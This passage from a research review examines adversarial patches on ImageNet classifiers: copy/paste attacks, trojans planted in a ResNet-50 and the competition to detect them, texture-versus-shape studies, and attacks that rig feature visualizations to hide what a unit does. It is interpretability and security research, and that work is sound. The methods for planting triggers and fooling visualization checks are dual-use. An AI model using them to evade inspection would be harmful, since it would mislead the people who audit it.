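The search found working objects for all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of, including those from the activation atlas and the 2021 patches. In most cases, the objects had features similar to those of the objects people had chosen. The search used ResNet-18, while the original attacks included some on InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, so many of these associations probably exist in more than one network.

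The researchers then ran the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They paired each class with the five classes that the network was most likely to confuse with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 pasted images. Each pasted image covered about 15% of the photograph. They measured success as the share of photographs assigned to the target class with the object, minus the share without it.

| Pasted images | Pairs of classes | Share that succeeded at least half the time |
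| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images that SNAFUE selected | similar | 6.9% |
| Pieces of photographs of the target itself | similar | 10.4% |
| Natural images that SNAFUE selected | clothing to traffic | 0.1% |

For the control in the middle row, the researchers screened the target's own photographs in the same proportion, which is close to what the comparison with a single toaster lacked. Even after this selection, nine in ten of the photographs failed to reach a 50% success rate, whereas the BigGAN patches were generally highly successful. The selected pictures of other things did almost as well as pictures of the target. When the classes are similar, a network can evidently respond about as strongly to an unrelated object as to a small piece of the target object.

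Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. These associations are probably shortcuts from the training photographs. Others look more like visual confusions, such as black and white birds leading to "killer whale" and parallel lines leading to "spatula".

The last row matters more for universal patches, which have to work on photographs that are nothing like their target. The researchers tried all 100 combinations of ten kinds of clothing and ten traffic-related classes, such as "jersey" and "fire engine". The patches from BigGAN usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did.

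This could mean that the patches rely on something that no natural object has, or has strongly enough. The right object may also have been missing from the collection, or the search may have missed it. The filter also removed the images that the network connected most strongly with the target, but the results with real pictures of the target suggest that restoring those images probably wouldn't close the gap.

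Later methods look for such objects without pasting. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) attacks CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, by using the network's own neurons to find objects that it wrongly connects with a class, and then generating whole pictures containing them. For pictures of ships that CLIP should mistake for trucks, the method produced 5.7 successful images on average, and the simpler methods produced none. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) shows photographs that clearly depict one ImageNet class but get the label of another, absent class because of an object that belongs to no ImageNet class. Errors of the traffic-light kind can therefore happen without anyone pasting or optimizing anything.

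### Planted triggers

In all of these studies, nobody knew beforehand which features the network associated with the target. A successful object shows that one association exists, but not whether the interpretation missed others. The benchmark in which a network labels photographs containing a fork as "cicada" solves this problem by planting the association, called a trojan, in advance.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a small picture, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style, such as wood grain, and four by a natural object, such as a fork. To plant the fork trojan, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training photographs, choosing ones that already contained forks. The small pictures produced the planted label 92–98% of the time, but the natural objects only 31–43%.

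The methods that most helped people find the triggers included SNAFUE, two that make patches with BigGAN, and one form of feature visualization. None of the methods helped people find the styles. The researchers also tested 16 methods that mark the most influential pixels in an image, using photographs with a planted picture. Most struggled to locate the picture better than a simple edge detector did. This is another reason to be cautious about Karmon and colleagues' finding that gradients often pointed away from their patches.

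A later competition used the same network and kept four more natural triggers secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports what the entrants guessed. The triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

| Method | What it produces | Triggers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
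| SNAFUE | natural images | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | feature visualizations | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | patches that a second generator redraws, with captions | 3 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | patches from a retrained BigGAN | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | a ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record at helping people find the original triggers, for which the best earlier score was 49%.

Among the entries, Prototype Generation found that maximizing the target's logit tended to hide the planted triggers behind stronger features that the network had learned in normal training. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 added terms to keep their patches from resembling the target class. This suggests that, without such terms, an optimizer often produces a class's ordinary features when these are stronger than the alternatives. They probably were stronger than the natural triggers that worked less than half the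 time.

Research on planted flaws has continued, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites both the benchmark and the competition. But success at finding planted triggers may not carry over to associations a network learns on its own. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, and the two methods that found all four secret triggers also compared the altered network with one that had no trojans. For an association that comes from ImageNet, such as the one between cats and cartons, there may be no clean network to compare with, because any network trained on the same photographs could have learned it too.

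## Texture and shape cues in ImageNet classifiers

Many patches are full of fur, scales, stripes or metallic sheen, and people often take this as proof that ImageNet networks recognize objects by texture. That reading combines three claims:

1. The patch contains texture, and the texture makes it work.
2. The texture is a real cue for the target class, so it helps to identify that class in ordinary photographs.
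3. The network relies on this cue when it classifies ordinary photographs.

A feature that makes a network output a class may not help it recognize real examples of that class. A flower patch made a face-recognition network output "Barack Obama", though petals don't help in recognizing a face. A feature can also be useful without being necessary. Stripes are a good cue for "zebra", but a network might still recognize most zebras without them.

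The worry behind the third claim is usually called shortcut learning. A network learns a shortcut when it depends on a cue that predicts the label on the benchmark but isn't what people mean by the class. For example, a network that labelled every grey, wrinkled surface "elephant" could do well on ImageNet without detecting an elephant's shape.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The standard evidence for reliance on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters all over an image. The paper defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a wall of bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle does not.

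To combine the two cues they used style transfer, which changes one image until its texture statistics match those of another. It measures texture with a Gram matrix,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer of a network. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger areas, so an eye or a bottle cap can count as texture too.

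The best-known example is an image of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a swan.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that four networks all classified correctly. People saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The table includes only answers that matched one of the two cues.

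| | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Even people whom the researchers told to ignore the shapes still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet networks are strongly biased towards texture, perhaps because texture is enough to do well on the benchmark. They cite BagNets, which can only add up evidence from small windows of the image. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. This is good evidence that very local cues predict ImageNet labels, which supports the second claim for texture in general. It is little help in judging the third claim, because a BagNet has no other cues to use.

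Geirhos et al. also repainted each ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to favour shape, and the original preference for texture came largely from the training photographs.

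In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which the researchers consider harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the design of this experiment. The texture in the images also includes colour and pieces of shape, such as the contours of chairs. It covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives more of it than in a photograph. The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

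They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

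| Cue suppressed | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

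The ResNet-50 with basic training kept four-fifths of its accuracy on images with little texture, but little more than a quarter on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training and architectures reduce this reliance. EfficientNet is one of several exceptions, so modern training doesn't guarantee the reduction.

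A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs in this test very confidently, and each photograph probably contained several cues that were enough on their own to identify the class. Texture mattered more in a second test than in the first. The second test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. But the classes with unusually high texture reliance included the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the American alligator, and telling a breed or species from similar ones may well require a close look at its coat or skin. This is relevant to patches because they usually target specific classes like these, such as "tree frog", rather than broad categories such as "frog".

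Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To check the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the score of the basic ResNet-50 to 0.54, while full shuffling reduced it to 0.07, so the lines don't explain the whole drop. But ConvNeXtV2 still scored 0.91 with the lines, and the gap between the two networks was larger with the lines alone (0.37) than with full shuffling (0.28). Much of the apparent benefit of modern networks could therefore come from their tolerance of artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues also mention that some modern training methods, which blank out parts of images, resemble shuffling.

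### How one network can pass for both

The cue-conflict experiment measures which cue determines the classifier's prediction when the cues indicate different classes, while the suppression experiment measures how much accuracy depends on each cue when they indicate the same class.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a network needs more than 5 points of evidence to report a class, and in a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 6 points and the fur adds 4. Removing the fur leaves 6 points, so the network still classifies the photograph as a cat, but removing the shape leaves only 4, so it fails. By the suppression test, the network relies on shape.

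If the picture is repainted with elephant skin, the skin covers the background as well as the cat, so it adds 10 points for "elephant", against 6 for the cat's shape. The network classifies the picture as "elephant", which counts as texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Restricting the skin to the cat's silhouette would reduce its contribution to about 4 points, and the network would classify the picture as "cat". Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture bias with filled silhouettes, which fits this explanation.

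The suppression result is no more reliable. If the smoothing filter also blurred the cat's outline and removed 2 of its 6 points, the network would fail that test as well. Comparing the two losses is fair only if both operations do about the same amount of damage.

### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalize the damage. They described each image with hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

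$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The index is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before and rises as they become less distinct. They then compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with a warp that suppresses shape by bending the image. At equal levels of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. This reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found.

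The idea is sound, but the result depends on whether the warp really destroys shape. As evidence that it does, the warp reduces two measures of edge similarity to almost nothing. But Jiang and colleagues also show that shifting an image by five pixels sharply lowers both measures, even though it leaves every shape intact. A gentle warp can also leave a dog's face recognizable, whereas shuffling cuts it up. Blur removes fine edges along with texture. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for these operations, networks, photographs and features.

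Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the cue-conflict score. The score depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. It also depends on which labels the network can choose from. When convolutional networks could give any of the 1,000 labels, their answers matched the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining 75%. With a restricted list of labels, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Shape therefore made up 16% of the matching answers with all 1,000 labels and 40% with the restricted list. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, likewise measured a texture bias of 55% for a baseline ResNet-50 in a cue-conflict test, well below the original 78%.

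Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate images for shape and texture, on which ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral. This balance is partly due to the design, because they took the shape images from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as "hourglass", and the texture images from ten with distinctive textures, such as "brain coral". The result shows that the network can use either cue where that cue is informative, but not which one it uses for a tabby cat. They also found that, among 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be better at using both cues.

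Kayyam (2026) takes the opposite view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that texture bias comes from convolution, which processes small neighbourhoods, and that more data will not remove it. In Kayyam's test, small networks learned to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots. Either cue was enough to tell them apart, but the networks followed the texture when the cues conflicted, and did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and suppression tests therefore gave the same result here. But the texture-only images were textured from edge to edge, which gives texture the same advantage in area that Burgert and colleagues criticized. Networks without convolution also did better with texture alone, which weakens the claim that convolution causes the bias.

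Kayyam also objects to calling texture a shortcut if that implies cheating, since the networks do what their design and training reward. The objection is fair, but the word is still useful for cases where the cue stops predicting the label. The young children who led a network to output "tricycle" are a clearer example of a shortcut than elephant skin, because they are not part of the object being classified.

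Other researchers have begun to word their results more carefully. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a shift in preference towards shape in a cue-conflict test but, citing Burgert and colleagues, does not describe this as reduced reliance on texture.

This evidence supports a weak form of the third claim. Standard ImageNet networks use texture and lose at least a fifth of their accuracy without it, but they also use shape, and which cue matters more depends on the test.

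### Patches made out of textures

Two studies from 2020 deliberately built patches from textures, so they bear more directly on the first two claims. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used Gram matrices from VGG19 to synthesize 30 textures for each ImageNet class. For each photograph, a search procedure chose a texture of the target class, a piece to cut from it, and a place to paste the piece, adding more pieces if one was not enough. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on several networks that had not been used to make the textures, and covered about 10% of the image on average. Plain coloured rectangles did badly at producing a chosen class because, Yang and colleagues explain, a blank rectangle can remove information but can't add evidence for any class.

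These patches are not universal, because the search adapts them to each photograph, but they show that a network can assign a class from texture alone, without a whole object. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used random pieces of real photographs as a baseline, and these had almost no effect. The search and the synthesis therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a texture such as fur is apparently not enough at its ordinary strength.

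Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, made a true universal patch, though not for ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-152 that recognizes 200 grocery products. The patch covers only about 0.4% of the image and has no target class, so any wrong answer counts. They made it in two stages:

1. They took 200 "hard examples", photographs that the network misclassified or classified with little confidence. They used Gram matrices to merge the textures of these photographs into one image, and pushed that image towards equal confidence in every class. The most influential pixels became the starting patch.
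2. They optimized the patch on "prototypes" instead of photographs. A prototype is an image computed to give one class a clear lead over all the others, much like a feature visualization.

Liu and colleagues justify the first stage by the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues had reported. Their own comparison of starting points suggests a different explanation:

| Starting point | Accuracy after the attack |
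| --- | --- |
| Merged texture from hard examples | 5.4% |
| One hard example | 16.1% |
| Plain white | 17.7% |
| Random noise | 19.0% |
| Pattern from an earlier universal attack | 21.1% |
| Merged texture from easy examples | 24.1% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Texture helped when it came from products that the network already had difficulty classifying. Texture from easy examples was a worse starting point than a blank white square, so texture as such does not explain the benefit. The hard-example texture also needed the fewest gradient steps to become any given class, though this is unsurprising given the push towards equal confidence.

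The comparison is limited evidence about content. Liu and colleagues give one result per starting point, so the differences among the weaker five could be due to chance. All six patches then went through the same optimization, which could have replaced much of the original texture. A good starting point may have helped only by keeping the optimizer from getting stuck.

The prototypes had a clearer effect. Training a patch on 1,000 of them reduced accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 12.4% for 1,000 product photographs. Matching the prototypes took about 2,000 photographs. A patch that can overcome the concentrated class features in a prototype can evidently also overcome the weaker ones in a photograph.

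The patch also worked on product classes that were not used to optimize it. When Liu and colleagues optimized on only 100 of the 200 classes, accuracy on the other 100 fell to 7.2%, compared with 40.3% for Brown and colleagues' method. On other networks, accuracy was 22.2% for ResNet-101 but 73.7% for VGG-16, where Brown and colleagues' method gave nearly the same result. A texture that disrupts classification in any network should have lowered accuracy more on VGG-16, so much of what this patch contains is probably specific to ResNets.

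### Why small patches oversample local cues

Suppose a network recognizes leopards by their outline and spots. In an ordinary photograph, the outline adds 10 to the leopard logit and the spots add 5, so the network relies mainly on the outline. But it responds to an outline only if the animal spans at least a third of the image's width.

A square patch that covers 5% of the image is 22% as wide as the image. An outline drawn inside it adds nothing, but spots can fill the whole patch at full contrast and might add 12 logits, more than they do on any real leopard. The optimizer will produce a patch full of spots. It would do the same for a second network that gets 5 logits from the outline and 10 from the spots, so seeing a spotted patch hardly helps to tell the two networks apart. If the chance of a spotted patch is 90% for the first network and 95% for the second, and the two were equally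 likely beforehand, seeing one raises the probability of the second from 50% to only 51%.

Universal patches also favor local cues because they have to work anywhere. They can't use cues that depend on the scene, such as an animal standing on the ground, or contours that continue past the patch's edge. In networks that average their feature vectors over the image, a repeating pattern can also raise the target class's score at every position it covers, while a single large shape may do so at only one or two. A patch's content therefore overrepresents the local cues among those the network has learned.

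Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They also attacked the networks that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to prefer shape, and found them no more resistant to texture patches than ordinary networks. Evidently, these networks still responded to texture after learning to use shape. However, the attack could only use textures, so the experiment doesn't show what an unrestricted optimizer would have produced.

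The bias is a matter of degree, because a patch can also contain a miniature of a whole object, as the toaster patch does. This works better for a baseball than for a volcano. Some local cues are small shapes rather than textures, such as the coloured circles that led to the traffic light in the bee experiment.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that units that detect texture patterns can also be very useful for classifying objects by shape. A striped patch might therefore activate such a unit without showing what the network normally uses it for.

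Researchers could test this argument with the shape-trained ResNet-50, whose weights are public. They would optimize universal patches for it and for a standard ResNet-50, at sizes from 2% to 50% of the image, then cut each patch into tiles, shuffle them and measure the attack success rate again. A patch that works as texture should still work after its tiles are shuffled. If small patches oversample local cues, shuffled small patches should still work on both networks, and shuffled large patches should fail more often on the shape-trained network.

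## Patches compared with feature visualizations and supernormal stimuli

Feature visualizations and patches are both made by optimizing an image against a fixed network, so they should overrepresent some of the same cues. Researchers have also compared such optimized images to supernormal stimuli, artificial objects that draw a stronger response from an animal than the natural ones they imitate. Both comparisons help explain what patches look like, but they can also make patches seem better understood than they are.

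### Repeated parts, strong colours and no scene

The eyes and fur in LaVAN patches and the brightly coloured box in the toaster patch are not part of a coherent scene, and neither are the repeated pieces of pepper in a "bell pepper" visualization.

The repetition itself can slightly raise a network's confidence. Many of the evolved patterns in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which psychologists later asked people to label, repeat one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence fell slightly in many images. They infer that networks learn parts of objects rather than their global structure, because a network that had learned the structure should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of fox ears. This doesn't quite follow. Training photographs almost never show an animal with extra ears, so even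 a network that uses overall shape would not have been trained to lower its "fox" score for them.

According to the same study, the patterns contain so little of each object because the search needs only features that distinguish a class from the others. The "baseball" pattern has red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water. The water shows that an optimized image can contain a class's usual surroundings as well as the object.

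Strong colours are easier to explain, because the basic objective doesn't reward natural ones. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, images made without constraints often have unnatural colours, so people who make visualizations penalize extreme pixel values or match the colours of small regions to real photographs. Patch makers often only clip pixel values to the valid range.

In *Sensory Optimization*, an essay on neural networks and art, Evans (2019) suggests two possible causes of the missing scene. Convolutional networks respond to small neighbourhoods, and a network can do well on ImageNet without detecting whether an object or scene is coherent. A further reason patches lack a scene is that they must work in any photograph and have little space.

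### Competition, size and readability

A feature visualization fills the whole frame, so the optimizer can spread evidence for the class everywhere, and nothing else in the image competes. A universal patch usually covers between 2% and 20% of the frame, and the target class has to outscore whatever the rest of the photograph shows.

Feature visualization, the easier task, often produces images that the network misclassifies. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) made visualizations for ImageNet classes with four methods and classified them with the network they were made for (here ResNet-50) and with CLIP.

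| Method | ResNet-50 predicts the intended class | CLIP predicts the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method from 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO, which fixes how strong each spatial frequency is | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which uses the network's feature statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL, which matches activity caused by real photographs | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | 69.1% |

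Standard feature visualizations often raise another class's logit above the target's. Patch training discourages this by maximizing the target's probability, so a patch is better evidence than a standard visualization of what makes a network predict one class rather than another.

Success on one network does not always carry over to another. ResNet-50 assigned every DeepInversion image to the intended class, but CLIP did so for fewer than a third. Patches also tend to lose much of their effect on networks that were not used to make them.

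Readability depends heavily on the method too. VITAL adjusts an image until the distribution of activity in several layers matches the distribution for real photographs of the class, rather than maximizing a score. This discourages repetition that the photographs lack. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well the images matched the class name and, in a harder task, to describe images without being told the class. VITAL did best in both. The second task is close to the missing experiment on naming patches, and it shows that such a test is practical. But VITAL's images are clear partly because the method uses reference photographs. They may show what the network's activity has in common with those photographs without showing which cues raise the class score most.

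The trojan benchmark by Casper and colleagues comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. They made patches and four kinds of feature visualization for the same target classes on the same network, produced 100 images per method for each trojan, and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Only the patches had to work when placed on other photographs. The scores measure how well people found the planted triggers, so they don't show which kind of image depicts its class better. The researchers also warn that an image with recognizable features may affect the network through "hidden motifs" rather than those features.

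### How far to trust a visualization

That warning applies to visualizations in general. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their visualizations showed whatever the researchers wanted. One of their methods combines a unit $F$ that responds to feathers with a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images made during visualization. In simplified form, the new unit computes

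$$A = \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big) + \max\big(0,\, D - kE\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, $E = 0$ and $A$ equals $D$. Anyone who visualizes the feather unit therefore gets a donut. When the researchers did this to the entire last layer of Inception-V1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

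A second method made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy. It needs no classifier, because visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers could therefore add components that activate only when activity exceeds the highest level that photographs cause. Universal patches also produce unusually long feature vectors, so they may push a network into the same range, where its behaviour on photographs poorly predicts how it will respond.

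Later attacks go further. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) replaces a feature's visualization with an arbitrary image while keeping the network's architecture and performance. It also offers a way to recover the feature's real meaning. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both the synthetic images and the natural photographs that seem to explain a unit, so checking a visualization against real photographs is not a complete safeguard.

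All of these attacks require access to the network, and nobody suspects tampering with the networks behind the toaster patch, so a test on an unaltered Inception-V1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity caused by a class visualization with the activity caused by photographs of that class, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In many of these layers, a cat visualization caused activity no more similar to a cat photograph's than to a pizza photograph's.

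Similarity rose in the last third of the network, which is unsurprising because the optimizer was raising a score in the final layer. Differences in the earliest layers might only reflect unusual colours and edges. The results in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because earlier work had found units there that respond to parts of objects.

The researchers also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points guarantees very little about the rest of it. If someone knows which images give a unit its maximum and minimum activation, and knows those two values, they can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because another network always exists with the same two extreme images but very different responses elsewhere. The proof covers networks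 in general, so a visualization may still be informative about a particular trained network.

Patches share part of this problem. A patch's attack success rate is measured directly on many photographs, so the patch's effect is more certain than the meaning of a visualization. But all of those photographs contain the patch, so the rate doesn't show how the network classifies ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and the same caution applies to patches. The copy/paste attacks follow this approach by testing an interpretation on a natural object.

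### Gulls, songbirds and sticklebacks

The biologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term "supernormal stimulus". Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. When Tinbergen presented chicks with various models, they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head.

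Tinbergen's group found similar effects in songbirds and sticklebacks. Small songbirds that laid pale blue eggs with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, although it was so large that they kept sliding off. Male sticklebacks, which defend their territory against other males, attacked wooden floats with red undersides. If the underside was redder than a real rival's, they attacked the float more vigorously than the rival.

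In each case, the experimenters knew which cue they had exaggerated because they made the models by hand and varied the size, colour or markings. They could also tell that the cue mattered in nature. "Supernormal stimulus" therefore means something more specific than "a stimulus that causes a strong response".

A supernormal stimulus also differs from mimicry. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* describes butterfly eyespots and the patterns of the mimic octopus as adversarial features in nature. A false eye could frighten a bird by looking enough like a real eye, without being a stronger stimulus than one.

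### From animals to networks

Evans applies the idea to feature visualizations, describing them as "simplified, off-distribution inputs" that, like Tinbergen's models, cause intense activity. The essay also discusses abstract prints by the artist Tom White, which networks classify as everyday objects and which often look like those objects to people too. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the speaker describes faint perturbations that shifted people's choices by 2–3%, then worries about "manipulative superstimuli" aimed at people. Neither example involves universal patches. Brown and colleagues explained their patch by its salience, which concerns how strongly a network responds but not what it responds to.

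If the analogy holds for patches, a patch contains a cue that the network uses to recognize the class, and it draws a stronger response than the natural object because that cue is stronger in the patch. For example, a toaster patch might have brighter metal and more prominent slots than any real toaster.

### Stronger than 1.4 million photographs

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, turned part of this idea into a measurement. Their method, XDream, is designed for experiments on living brains, where researchers can't compute gradients. A genetic algorithm proposes 20 codes at a time, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the pictures that cause the most activity supply the next round. After 500 rounds, or 10,000 pictures, the researchers calculate the relative activation

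$$r = \frac{a(x^*)}{\max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} a(x)}$$

where $a$ is the activity of the chosen unit and $x^*$ is the best picture in the last round. If $r$ is greater than 1, the picture excites the unit more than any of about 1.43 million ImageNet photographs. They call such pictures "super stimuli".

In CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, the highest activation of the "goldfish" output was 30.67 for a random sample of 10,000 photographs and 40.55 for all of ImageNet. XDream's picture reached 72.42, which is 1.79 times the ImageNet maximum. XDream's picture for the "loudspeaker" output had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but didn't show a realistic one.

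*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), the published version, reports results for four layers in each of seven networks, usually with 100 units per layer. The optimized pictures significantly outperformed the best ImageNet photographs in 26 of the 28 layers, all except the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The method also worked on a network trained to classify scenes, even though its generator was trained on ImageNet.

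These results show that optimized images can activate a unit more strongly than even very carefully selected natural images, which the comparison with a single toaster could not show. But they concern whole images and the activity of single units, so the optimized images didn't have to outweigh a competing object. For output units, the size of the ratio also means little beyond the fact that it exceeds 1. Adding 100 to every class's logit would reduce the goldfish ratio from 1.79 to 1.23 without changing any of the network's predictions.

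Exceeding 1 isn't evidence of exaggeration either. The set of all possible images includes every photograph in ImageNet, so the best possible image must score at least as high as the best photograph, whatever the unit responds to. XDream is notable for finding such images with few trials and no gradients. Xiao and Kreiman note that an optimal stimulus doesn't show which of its features affect the unit's response or how that response depends on context.

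### A predicted response to faces

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, May 2026) reported a similar result for a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the internal activity of a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent used gradient ascent to find still images that would raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area relative to the rest of the cortex. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects.

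All five runs produced facial features such as eyes, noses and jaws. The researchers didn't use an image generator, which might have supplied faces of its own, so these features must have come from the models. The best greyscale image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Measured from the response to random noise, which was about −0.02, the ratio is closer to 3.6.

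Here the visible content matches the region's known preference, as the analogy requires. But a single photograph is a weak comparison, and nobody measured an actual brain's response. The colour version also had a fine texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent describe as adversarial. It scored 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale image, so we can't tell from the score how much came from the face and how much from the texture. They conclude that the optimizer found patterns that produce a stronger response in the model than photographs can, not that the model treats the image as an ordinary face.

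### Patches that help

A patch can also make an object easier to recognize. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimized patches and surface textures so that existing networks would correctly classify the objects carrying them. These designs improved recognition, including in images degraded by effects such as fog. The researchers also used them to help a simulated drone find its landing pad.

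In the notation of the patch objective, an unadversarial patch for class $c$ solves

$$\arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim c,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P_c(A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Unlike a universal adversarial patch, an unadversarial patch is applied to photographs $x$ from class $c$ itself. A toaster patch should therefore also be unadversarial when stuck on a real toaster.

An unadversarial patch can help a network recognize an object, which fits the analogy with supernormal stimuli but doesn't show that the patch exaggerates a natural cue. Adding a stronger version of a toaster's own cues should help a network recognize a toaster, but so would any pattern that reliably raises the toaster logit, even one unrelated to toasters, much as a printed code helps a scanner identify a product without depicting it. An unadversarial patch could also rely on features already present in the object, which a universal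 patch can't assume.

### Where the analogy fits and where it doesn't

The analogy explains well why natural images make poor patches. A small photograph of a toaster contains toaster cues only at their ordinary strength, and the rest of the scene usually outweighs them. Selecting for stronger cues should help, as it did in XDream.

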